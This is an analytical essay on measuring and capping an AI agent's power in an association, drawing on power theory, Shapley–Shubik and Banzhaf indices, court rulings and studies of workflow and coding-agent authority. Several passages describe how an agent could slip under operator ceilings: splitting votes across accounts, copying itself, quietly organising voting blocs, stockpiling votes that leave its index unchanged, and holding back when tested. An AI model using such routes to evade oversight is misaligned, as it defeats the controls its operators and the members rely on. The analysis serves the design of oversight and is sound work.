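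The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks unused power matters in itself. In the republican tradition he defends, freedom means that nobody is in a position to interfere with you at will. A review of *Republicanism and Political Theory* gives the example of the American colonists, who would have been unfree even under perfectly benign British rulers, because those rulers could have used their power whenever they liked. On this view, the association's members are worse off as soon as the agent gets its database access, however well it behaves.

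In *Dahl's power and republican freedom* (2008), Pettit argues that Dahl's analysis of power needs only small corrections and one extension to define domination. The extension allows for power exercised other than by separate acts, and for effects that are not separate events. But a budget needs separate acts to charge, and the extended analysis no longer relies on them.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the republican and liberal conceptions of freedom identify different things or the same thing under two definitions. If they identify different things that usually occur together, a low count of interferences would be some evidence, but not proof, that the agent isn't dominating anyone.

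*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that nobody can meet Pettit's standard. The people need enough power to resist their government, and with that much power they could dominate any individual. Likewise, members who can jointly overrule the agent could also jointly expel one of their own. If an operator takes the database access away from the agent, somebody else will still have it.

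### Does Dahl's definition already cover this?

Baldwin defends Dahl against the claim that his concept of power leaves out agenda control and the shaping of wants. Bachrach and Baratz never cited Dahl's 1957 paper and attacked only one of the six working measures in *Who Governs?*. Lukes conceded in 2015 that the 1957 definition covers agenda control and the shaping of wants, though he thought it too broad to have guided the New Haven research. Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. In 1976, following his student Jack Nagel, he revised his definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour, partly to cover anticipated reactions.

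Baldwin seems to be right about the definition, but the budget still has no action by the agent to charge. To apply Dahl's formula to the twelve abandoned motions, we have to choose an act to compare with its absence, and the obvious choice is giving the agent the job of reviewing motions. Six motions pass without that act and none pass with it, so the measure is six, but the act is the board's. On the 1976 definition, the cause is the agent's preferences, which aren't an action either.

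The operator could instead deduct a standing charge of half a motion a month for as long as the agent has the job. The agent could lower the charge only by giving up the job or by convincing members that it won't oppose them. To set the rate, the operator would have to know how many motions members would have brought if the agent weren't there.

### Power and luck

The members might have dropped the twelve motions anyway, in which case the agent got what it wanted without having any power over the result. Brian Barry, whose definitions Lukes and Haglund quote, defines "luck" as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If a fee rise that the agent favours would pass with probability 0.7 anyway and 0.9 if the agent writes in support, the agent's luck is 0.7 and its decisiveness is 0.2.

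For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful. An agent that can raise the fee only when most members already lean that way has less power than one that can also raise it against their wishes, even if both have a decisiveness of 0.2 today. Decisiveness is essentially Dahl's measure applied to an outcome the actor wants. A budget charges for decisiveness under members' current preferences, whereas power in Barry's sense also depends on preferences they might have instead.

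Keith Dowding took the distinction between luck and power further, arguing that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that they get what they want without acting because of the way society is structured. His main example is capitalists, whom elected governments have their own reasons to please. He warned against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. To tell luck from power, he would ask what happens when someone challenges the group's interests, because a group that is only lucky can't respond.

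Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians by going about their normal business, without deliberately intervening. They also think luck explains nothing when the same people benefit year after year. The Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, so the distribution of power is partly a political choice, and calling it luck obscures that choice.

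An operator can apply Dowding's test by putting forward a motion that the agent dislikes, perhaps in a simulation, and seeing whether the agent can defeat it. If it can't, its past successes were luck, and the operator shouldn't charge for them. However, an agent that recognises the test might hold back. And if the agent is systematically lucky, Lukes and Haglund's objection still applies, because somebody designed the submission form and gave the agent its job, and the operator can change both.

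### What the definitions disagree about

In 1964, Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four distinct meanings among them. The definitions came from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with the economist Martin Shubik, the political scientists Dahl and James March, the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the sociologist Georg Karlsson. To show how the meanings differ, Riker imagined three people who had equal chances to affect an outcome but could not influence one another.

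| Definition | What it measures | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | Chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/3 each |
| March | Ability to narrow the possible outcomes | Equal, with no number |
| Dahl | Change in the probability of another's response | 0 |
| Cartwright | Strongest net force that one person can exert on another | 0 |
| Karlsson | Range over which one person can vary another's reward | 0 |

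The zero for Karlsson is debatable, because if one person's vote can change the outcome and the others care about the outcome, the vote also changes their reward. Dahl's definition and Shapley and Shubik's clearly differ, though. If the agent and two members each hold a third of the votes and none of them can persuade the others, the agent has a third of the power under Shapley and Shubik's definition and none under Dahl's.

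Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. One resembles a recipe. Heating iron makes it glow, so heat is the cause. Dahl's and Karlsson's definitions use this idea, because they describe how one person can affect another. Under the other idea, the cause is the full set of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a result. Shapley and Shubik's definition is closer to this, because it divides control of the outcome among everyone who votes. Riker was first inclined to banish the concept of power altogether. Failing that, he asked that every definition specify which idea of cause it uses. An operator who charges letters by Dahl's measure and limits proxies by a voting index is therefore limiting two different quantities, and how far an agent is below one limit doesn't show how far it is below the other.

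### What a ceiling can reach

A ceiling can limit power that depends on something the agent holds and the operator can list. Database access is the clearest case. The operator can also limit how many gatekeeping jobs the agent has, such as drafting the agenda and reviewing motions. This would reduce anticipated reactions to the extent that members fear what the agent could do in those jobs. The yearly budget leaves the agent's right to review motions in place, but repealing the bylaw would end it.

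Neither a ceiling nor a budget covers the remaining cases. A member who wrongly expects the agent to object is reacting to their own belief, which the agent did nothing to create. The member who no longer wants to run the training programme may still not want to after the agent gives up the work. The submission form will keep complaints about staff off the agenda until the board rewrites the form, whatever limits the operator sets for the agent.

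Even where a ceiling applies, the operator has to decide how to count what the agent holds. Morriss warns against a second fallacy, equating power with the resources it depends on. A hundred proxy votes can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one, so their number alone doesn't show how much power they give the agent.

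## The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf voting power indices

Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and nobody can pass one alone, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%.

A member can also hold votes and have no power. From 1958 to 1972, the six countries in what is now the EU's Council of Ministers had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg had the single vote, and *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that it could never affect the outcome. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes for a proposal could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive.

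A power index measures how often each player is pivotal, meaning that it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining. Shapley and Shubik (1954) offered their index to people who design legislatures in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, because the mathematics of a voting system can easily hide a bias that its designers never intended. The operator of an AI agent could set a maximum for the agent's index, or penalize the agent for each action that raises it.

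### Two ways to count

Both indices start from a simple voting game, which is a list of players and a rule that determines which coalitions can carry a decision. The coalition of all players wins, the empty coalition loses, and adding players never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The function v(S) equals 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. For a player i outside S, the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is 1 if i is pivotal to S, meaning that S loses without i and wins with i, and 0 otherwise.

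The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely. If there are n players, i could join 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions of the others, and the index is the share of these to which i is pivotal:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented it in 1965.

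The Shapley–Shubik index treats all orders of joining as equally likely. The players join one at a time, and the one who completes a winning coalition is pivotal. There are n! possible orders, and the index is the share of them in which i is pivotal. If S has s members, then s!(n − s − 1)! of the orders put exactly those members ahead of i, so

Shapley–Shubik(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

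Suppose the association pays a bill only if the treasurer approves it and either the agent or the secretary does too. The treasurer could join four coalitions: the empty one, the agent alone, the secretary alone, or both. He is pivotal to all but the empty one. The agent is pivotal only when the treasurer has approved and the secretary hasn't. The three can approve in six possible orders. The treasurer is pivotal in the four where he comes second or third. In the other two, whoever comes second is pivotal.

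| | Treasurer | Agent | Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal to how many of 4 coalitions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index, scaled to sum to one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pivotal in how many of 6 orders | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Every order has exactly one pivotal player, so the Shapley–Shubik values always sum to one. The Banzhaf values usually have a different sum, and many users rescale them to sum to one.

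The two indices give different amounts here but the same ranking. Napel notes that they rank players the same way in any game defined by voting weights, and that neither puts a player below someone with fewer votes. Some other indices, such as Holler–Packel, can do so. The Holler–Packel index counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left. If five players have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and need 51 to win, it gives 2/15 to the player with 20 votes and 3/15 to each player with 15. Napel thinks such results may reveal something about the game, but an operator is unlikely to want a ceiling based on an index that can assign more power to players with fewer votes.

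### Influence or a share of the spoils

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things. The Banzhaf index measures what they call "I-power", a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from the theory of bargaining over money, and they read it as an estimate of "P-power", the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

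The Banzhaf index is close to Dahl's measure. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines voting power as the probability that a motion passes if the voter votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if the voter votes no. This is the combined measure M* that Dahl derived for senators, and it equals the Banzhaf index when everyone else votes by tossing a coin. In the payments example, a bill goes through with probability 1/2 if the agent supports it and 1/4 if the agent opposes it, so the agent's voting power is 1/4.

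The Banzhaf index can also be used to price a vote. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a motion passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the others will vote. According to Felsenthal and Machover, this person should pay at most £1 million times a player's Banzhaf index for that player's vote. The agent's approval would therefore be worth up to £250,000.

The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that voters seldom have spoils to divide. A committee usually decides whether to do something, and the decision affects everybody. He allowed exceptions such as a party convention, where the winning candidate can reward the delegations that supported them. Most of what the association's members vote on, such as the subscription fee, fits Coleman's description.

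If an AI agent and two other players decide by unanimity, each has an unscaled Banzhaf index of 1/4. If they switch to majority rule, each has 1/2, because the other two are more likely to split than to agree on yes. Each player's share of a prize is 1/3 under both rules, and so is the scaled Banzhaf index. An operator who watched only shares would miss that the agent had become twice as likely to decide the outcome. In principle, the unscaled Banzhaf index is the better of the two for limiting influence.

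Napel interprets the Shapley–Shubik index without reference to a prize. If the keenest supporters of a proposal join first, the pivotal player is the least enthusiastic one whose support is still necessary, and that player can demand changes in return. Felsenthal and Machover, however, suspect that nobody can give P-power a consistent mathematical form, because no convincing general theory covers bargaining among more than two players.

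### What a hundred proxies are worth

The choice of index matters far more in the general meeting than in the payments example. Suppose the agent casts its hundred proxies together, the other 900 members vote individually, and a motion needs 501 votes. The agent is pivotal if between 401 and 500 of the others vote yes. If each of them votes by tossing a coin, the probability of this is 0.999, which is the agent's Banzhaf index. The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that voters join the yes side in a random order, so the number of members ahead of the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 900. The agent is pivotal for 100 of these 901 numbers, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.11.

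If limited to one tenth of all votes, the agent would therefore have a little over a tenth of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index and almost complete control by the Banzhaf index.

The gap comes from what each index assumes about how members vote. The Banzhaf index assumes they decide independently, so their yes and no votes nearly cancel and a hundred votes cast together decide the outcome. Napel describes a model that leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. In this model, all members have the same probability of voting yes, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Most motions then pass or fail by a wide margin, so the agent's proxies don't change the result.

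These values were easy to calculate only because 900 of the players are identical. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, from 1,024 for ten players to 1,048,576 for twenty, and the number of orders grows even faster. Napel describes two ways to reduce the computation. One is to group coalitions by their total votes, which works well when many players have equal weights, and the other is to check a random sample of coalitions or orders.

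Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, trained neural networks to predict both indices for games with up to 50 players. They couldn't compute exact values to train on, so they estimated them from 10,000 random coalitions per game. The networks' errors were small, but grew when a network trained on games of one size was applied to games of another. An operator monitoring a single association can sample coalitions directly instead of training a network. With 10,000 random coalitions, the standard error of a Banzhaf index is at most 0.005. Computation is therefore a minor obstacle, and the assumptions about voters matter much more.

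### Testing the assumptions

*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech 2002) tested the two indices on a large sample of British companies. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and case studies and market experience suggest when a large shareholder effectively controls a company. A good index should give that shareholder a value close to one. The value should be lower when other large shareholders could oppose the biggest one than when thousands of small investors hold the remaining shares. The Banzhaf index reflected these differences much better than the Shapley–Shubik index.

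Election results are evidence against the coin-flip assumption. If n people voted by tossing coins, the share of yes votes would get closer to one half as n grew, so large elections would be much closer than small ones. One voter's chance of being decisive would fall in proportion to 1/√n. If large elections are no closer than small ones in percentage terms, that chance falls in proportion to 1/n.

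Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model of voting against presidential votes in the US states from 1960 to 2000, elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and European national elections. If each voter decided by a coin flip, the percentage margin between the two leading parties would shrink as n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. It shrank as n^−0.16 in the presidential data and as roughly n^−0.1 over all the elections. The chance of casting a decisive vote therefore falls as about n^−0.9, which is close to 1/n. In an electorate a hundred times larger, a voter's chance of being decisive is about 63 times smaller, whereas under the coin-flip model it would be ten times smaller.

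This is because voters don't move independently. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a region or country, and a larger electorate doesn't average the shift away. To check this, Gelman and colleagues adjusted the presidential votes of congressional districts to make each national result a tie, then shuffled the districts among the states at random. This removed the common swings, and the margins then shrank as n^−0.494, almost exactly as the coin-flip model predicts.

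The test concerns the Banzhaf index and its relatives. The election data don't count against the Shapley–Shubik index in the same way, because it gives each of n equal voters exactly 1/n. They also don't contradict Leech, who studied large blocs of shares rather than single voters in electorates of different sizes. They do suggest that 0.999 is far too high for the agent's hundred proxies unless the members' opinions are independent of one another.

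Defenders of the indices reply that an index describes a set of rules and was never meant to predict votes. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't give everybody equal success. In 1995 the four largest EU countries had ten votes each in the Council of Ministers. That rule was meant to equalise only the part of each country's power that came from the rule itself, not diplomatic skill or political weight. Measuring that part means ignoring everything known about the voters and treating every division of the votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the result doesn't validly measure the power that known voters have over known issues.

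Gelman and colleagues accept a measure that ignores the details of particular elections, provided its general assumptions hold on average. A model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because it can give every voter the same role and still let neighbours vote alike.

This reply is weaker for an operator than for someone writing a constitution, because the operator knows who the association's members are and how they have voted. Suppose the records show that the share of members in favour of a motion averages 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The agent's proxies are then decisive about 42% of the time. If 80% of the members support the next motion, the proxies will almost certainly not affect the result. Both estimates are better guides to what the agent can do than an index that ignores the records.

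### Charging for a rise in the index

Even an operator who accepts the assumptions can't use an index to set a sensible amount to count against an agent's limit. Suppose the agent holds 2 votes, two rivals hold 49 each, and a motion needs 51. Any two of the three can pass a motion, so the agent's Banzhaf index is 1/2. Shapley and Shubik noticed that when two large interests are equal in size, small holders have more power per share than large ones, and thought this situation would be highly unstable.

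Now let the agent take votes from one of its rivals, perhaps by persuading members to move their proxies.

| Votes taken | Agent | First rival | Second rival | Agent's Banzhaf index | Agent's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 49 | 49 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 42 | 9 | 49 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 47 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 48 | 50 | 1 | 49 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 1 |

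The first 40 votes leave the index at 1/2, so the operator charges nothing for them. The remaining 9 raise it to 1, so the operator charges 1/2 for them. None of that charge is for the first 7 of the 9, so all of it falls on the last two votes, even though the agent could not have reached 51 without the others.

The 47 votes that the agent can take without changing its index can still give it more power later. Suppose a member resigns and the second rival loses one vote, while a motion still needs 51. If the agent has only its original 2 votes, its index falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If it has already collected the other 47, its index rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because nothing can now pass without it. The agent gains this power without doing anything at the time of the resignation.

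A player's index can also rise because of changes the player had no part in. Felsenthal and Machover found that Luxembourg gained power when new countries joined the Council of Ministers in 1973, 1981 and 1995, mainly because of mistakes in allocating the voting weights. An operator who counted every rise in an agent's index against it could therefore penalize the agent for other people's mistakes.

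The agent can have great influence while its own index falls. If it gives its 2 votes to one of the two rivals who hold 49 each, that rival has 51 and controls every decision. The agent has chosen who runs the association, but its index has dropped from 1/2 to zero. An operator who gave the agent credit for reductions in its index would even increase its allowance for doing this.

All this is true because an index measures the power that a distribution of votes gives each player, and casting the votes doesn't change the distribution. A power index could therefore serve as a rough ceiling. A ceiling of 1/2 would let the agent in the example collect 47 votes but not another.

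Such a ceiling would cover only votes. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, remark that economists' rich theory of power in committees doesn't extend to other settings. They start from a player's "menu", the set of outcomes the player can bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a player's menu contains both results if the player is pivotal and only one otherwise. The same idea works for procedures that assign jobs or houses, where a player's power over someone else depends on how many results the player can bring about for that person. This approach requires a fixed procedure in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, so it applies to the agent's proxies but not to its letters.

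### Splitting votes and forming blocs

An agent might also change its index by dividing its votes among several names, which game theorists call false-name manipulation. Suppose the agent holds two of five votes and three other members hold one each. The agent then registers a second account and gives it one of its votes.

| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik index as one player | Total as two players |
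|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

Splitting the agent's votes between two accounts lowers its total Shapley–Shubik index under majority rule and raises it under unanimity. The scaled Banzhaf index gives the same figures. But if both accounts always vote together, the agent can pass or block the same proposals as before. Under majority rule, an agent close to a ceiling on its index could therefore get below it by opening another account.

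Splitting a player in two never changes its total unscaled Banzhaf index, but splitting it in three can. In the 1958 Council, France and Germany each had an index of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three had agreed always to vote as one, their bloc would have had only 0.75. They warn that voting power doesn't add up as money does. Conversely, a single player with ten votes could raise its total from 0.75 to 0.8125 by posing as three. The operator can prevent this by treating all accounts under common control as one player, provided it can find them.

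Real players can gain by forming a bloc if they first vote among themselves. Gelman imagines nine voters who each choose a side by coin toss and decide by majority. If some form a bloc, they hold an internal vote and then all vote for whichever side won.

| Arrangement | Chance that a bloc member is decisive | Chance that an outsider is decisive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
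| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

If three of nine voters form a bloc, each member's chance of deciding the outcome rises from 0.273 to 0.391. A member decides how the bloc votes whenever the other two disagree, and the bloc then casts all three votes together. The other six voters fall to 0.156 each, and they lose more in total than the three gain, so the average falls. If the six then form two blocs of three, everyone ends up at 0.250, which is better for the six than 0.156 but lower than the 0.273 everyone had without blocs.

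Gelman compares forming voting blocs to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. Here the selfish act is to cooperate with a few others. He shows that if each person votes by coin flip, average voting power is highest with no blocs, because a bloc that splits 10 to 8 internally casts all 18 votes for the majority's choice.

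The best size for a single bloc in a large electorate of n voters is about 1.4√n. In an association of 1,000 members, that is about 44 people, each of whom would have a 10% chance of being decisive, compared with 2.5% if nobody formed a bloc. Blocs of two gain nothing, and neither do large groups of people who already agree, because their internal votes are rarely close enough for one member to change the result.

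An agent that passes messages among members is well placed to organise such a bloc, for example by introducing 44 people to one another and suggesting that they vote together. This would quadruple their power and reduce everyone else's, but the agent would incur no charge on its own index, because it isn't in the bloc and holds no more votes than before.

### The index in court

American courts have had to decide whether a power index is good enough to use in real voting systems. Most counties in New York State once had a board of supervisors that gave each town an equal say regardless of population. After the US Supreme Court required equal representation in the 1960s, some counties kept their boards and gave supervisors different numbers of votes.

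Two such plans reached the New York Court of Appeals in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). In Washington County, where the towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 people, the board had proposed one vote for every 279 residents. Citing Banzhaf, the court held that a legislator's chance of casting the decisive vote, rather than his number of votes, should ideally match his constituency's share of the population. A legislator who represented 60% of the people and cast 60% of the votes would have all the power whenever a simple majority was enough.

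The court deliberately left out influence over colleagues. It accepted that some legislators will always have more sway because of their expertise, wealth or reputation, and found nothing unconstitutional in that. Only the power that came from the votes themselves had to match population. Since nobody could judge this by looking at a plan, each board had to produce a computer analysis to show that its plan was fair. Judge Breitel dissented because he thought the people challenging a plan should have to prove it unfair, and that counties should be free to experiment within reasonable limits.

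Boards then looked for weights that would pass. In *Franklin v. Krause*, a later case in the same court, an analyst had reviewed over 2,000 combinations of votes by computer and given a hundred to the board's attorney, who gave the board about half a dozen to choose from. *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* quotes a 1972 law in which Nassau County adopted the same standard, the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote.

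The US Supreme Court declined to adopt the Banzhaf index in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). Residents of Brooklyn had challenged a powerful city board on which three officials elected by the whole city had two votes each and the five borough presidents had one each, although Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The city argued for the Banzhaf index, under which the largest gap in voting power between residents of different boroughs was 30.8% of the ideal on non-budget matters. The gap was 78% when measured by population per representative, with the citywide officials included.

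The court used the 78% figure and held the board unconstitutional. It repeated its view from a 1971 case that Banzhaf's method "remains a theoretical one". The method took no account of party, race or voting habits, and it didn't reflect how the board worked in practice. The justices also thought that people have a right to equal representation whatever their chance of deciding an outcome. Justice Blackmun, who suspected that the majority was right to reject the index, added that even 30.8% would have been too much.

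The first of these objections resembles the one that Gelman and colleagues later supported with data. The court settled for counting people instead of replacing the index with a better estimate of each district's actual power over legislation, because it thought that measuring this power would be a difficult and constantly changing task.

Weighted voting continued after the ruling. Infoplease's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris (1989)* (2005) reports that in 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the system in Delaware County, New York, where each supervisor's votes closely follow the town's population. Sidney has about twelve times as many people as Bovina, so its supervisor has about twelve times as many votes, which is the simple proportionality that the *Iannucci* court had distrusted.

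The Banzhaf index also remained in use. In *Updates and Answers on Redistricting and Re-Weighting County Voting Systems* (2022), LaVigne, Benjamin and colleagues count 16 New York counties that still have boards of supervisors with weighted votes, and teach officials to check the weights with the index. In their nine-district example, the largest district has 14.9% of the population. It has 13.1% of the voting power when votes are proportional to population, and 14.1% after they adjust the weights. They have no formula for the right weights, so they try different combinations and compare the results.

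A set of weights that works for one majority threshold may not work for another. When Ontario County needed new weights after the 2020 census, the consultancy CGR tested about a thousand combinations. CGR's *Ontario County Weighted Voting* recommends two sets, one for simple-majority votes and one for two-thirds votes.

The association's operator would face a more extreme version of the same problem. With a simple majority, the agent's hundred proxies have a Banzhaf index of 0.999. If a change to the bylaws needs 667 votes out of 1,000, the index is practically zero, because it treats the other 900 votes as coin tosses, which almost never produce the 567 yes votes the agent would need. A ceiling based on the index would forbid the proxies for ordinary motions and allow them for changes to the bylaws. But members are likely to propose such a change only when they expect wide support, and a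 hundred votes could then decide it.

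## Measures built for systems that contain AI agents

The hundred proxies matter only when the members vote. For most of the year, the association's agent drafts letters, prepares payments and updates records without a vote. Its power over this work depends on which steps it can take and who else has to take part. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to measure power in systems where people and AI agents work together. Most keep the idea of a winning coalition but define winning as finishing a task or bringing about an outcome.

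### Power in a workflow

In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) apply the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices to workflows. They draw each workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which each step uses up tokens from earlier steps and produces tokens for later ones. They list who can carry out each step. A coalition wins if its members can complete the workflow without anyone else.

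The paper also proposes two measures that are quicker to compute. "Usability" credits a player for each step it can do, dividing the credit equally among all players who can do that step. "Gatekeeper" gives credit only for steps that directly enable later ones.

Their simplest example has three steps in a row and three players. The steps could be entering a bill, checking it and paying it, and the players could be the association's treasurer, its AI agent and its secretary. The table gives the players' scores in that order.

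| Who can do what | Shapley–Shubik | Usability | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: all three can do every step | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Bottleneck: only the treasurer can pay | 1, 0, 0 | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Funnel: only the treasurer can pay, and the secretary can't check | 1, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 |

The Banzhaf index, scaled to sum to one, gives the same figures as the Shapley–Shubik index. Both indices detect the bottleneck, since the treasurer can finish the job alone and nobody can finish it without him. But they give the funnel the same scores, even though the secretary has lost the ability to check bills and the agent hasn't. Marino and colleagues conclude that the voting indices can't distinguish a sudden concentration of power from a gradual one.

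The zeros are a bigger problem for an operator. The agent might enter and check every bill, and the treasurer might pay whatever it submits to him. The agent's index would still be zero, because the index measures who is indispensable, and the treasurer could have done all of this himself.

The measures that are easier to compute also have faults. Gatekeeper misses the bottleneck entirely, because paying is the last step and unlocks no others. Usability gives too much weight to early steps. In a model of table football, the ball must pass from defence to midfield to attack before anyone can score. With one player in each zone, all three are equally necessary, and the voting indices give each 0.333. Usability gives the defender 0.611, the midfielder 0.278 and the attacker 0.111, because its average includes attacks that break off early.

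Marino and colleagues also tested a workflow with two parallel branches, both of which must finish before the last step. Two players can do one branch, and only the third can do the other.

| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Banzhaf, scaled | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Usability | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.403 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

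This is the same game as the bill that needs approval from the treasurer and either the agent or the secretary, so the voting indices give the same values as before. Gatekeeper again gives all the players the same value, because it depends only on who can start the two branches.

These measures are best suited to diagnosis. Before the agent starts, they can show the association where its work depends on a single player. They can't support a budget, because entering a bill doesn't change anyone's index. A ceiling on the index would let the agent do nearly everything, as long as someone else could have done it. The model also assumes that every player takes each step as soon as it becomes possible, and that the diagram includes the goal. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may pursue aims other than the organisation's, and that success may depend on side effects outside the diagram.

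They also consider the voting indices too slow for real organisations, since the computing time grew exponentially as the number of players rose from 6 to 20. Random sampling of coalitions would reduce the time, but an AI agent can still add players by copying itself.

### What copies do to a power index

Suppose an action needs the user's approval and any one of k identical agents to carry it out. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that the players join in a random order. If the user joins first, the next agent to join is pivotal; otherwise, the user is pivotal. The user joins first with probability 1/(k + 1), so this is the agents' combined probability of being pivotal.

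| Number of agents | Each agent's index | All agents together | User's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1/90 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Adding copies lowers the agents' total Shapley–Shubik index from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, though each copy can do as much as before. The unscaled Banzhaf index has a similar fault. With k agents, each agent's value is 1/2ᵏ, so the total is 1/2 for one or two agents, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four. If the operator capped the agents' total Shapley–Shubik index at 1/10, a single agent would be far above the cap, but could comply by making eight copies of itself.

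The fall would make sense if the agents were rival contractors. A user who dislikes one contractor's terms can hire another, so each has less bargaining power when there are more of them. Copies of one program probably don't compete this way, and if one refuses a task, the others are likely to refuse it too.

As with accounts under common control, an operator could treat all the copies as one player, which restores the index to 1/2. This is easy enough for exact copies with the same instructions, but harder for two agents that run on the same model and work for different departments.

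### Who can bring about an outcome

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by not dividing up a fixed total. They studied coding agents, which edit files and run programs on a user's computer, and listed 599 outcomes that such a system might have the authority to bring about, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, they looked for every group of people and AI agents that can bring it about but could not if any one member dropped out. They call these groups minimal sufficient coalitions, and each participant a "principal".

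They derive three measures from these groups.

- *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
- *Authority Separation* is the number of participants in the smallest group for an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
- *Principal Authority* is a score for one participant. For each outcome, the participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if no such group does. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes.

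If an action needs the user and any one of k copies, each copy forms a group of two with the user. Each copy therefore scores 1/2 on that outcome, whatever the value of k. The scores don't have to sum to one, so adding a copy doesn't lower the others' scores.

Using the smallest group rather than an average over groups serves the same purpose. Suppose an agent can bring about an outcome with one partner, then gains a second way that takes two partners. An average would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, although the agent has lost nothing.

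Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations across OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI. The table gives the results for several of these configurations. "Yolo" is Gemini CLI's name for a mode that rarely asks the user to confirm anything.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Authority Separation | Assistant's score | User's score | AI reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
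| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 | 0.233 | – |
| Codex, AI reviewer approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 | – | 0.457 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 | 0.395 | – |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 | 0.006 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI reviewer | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 |

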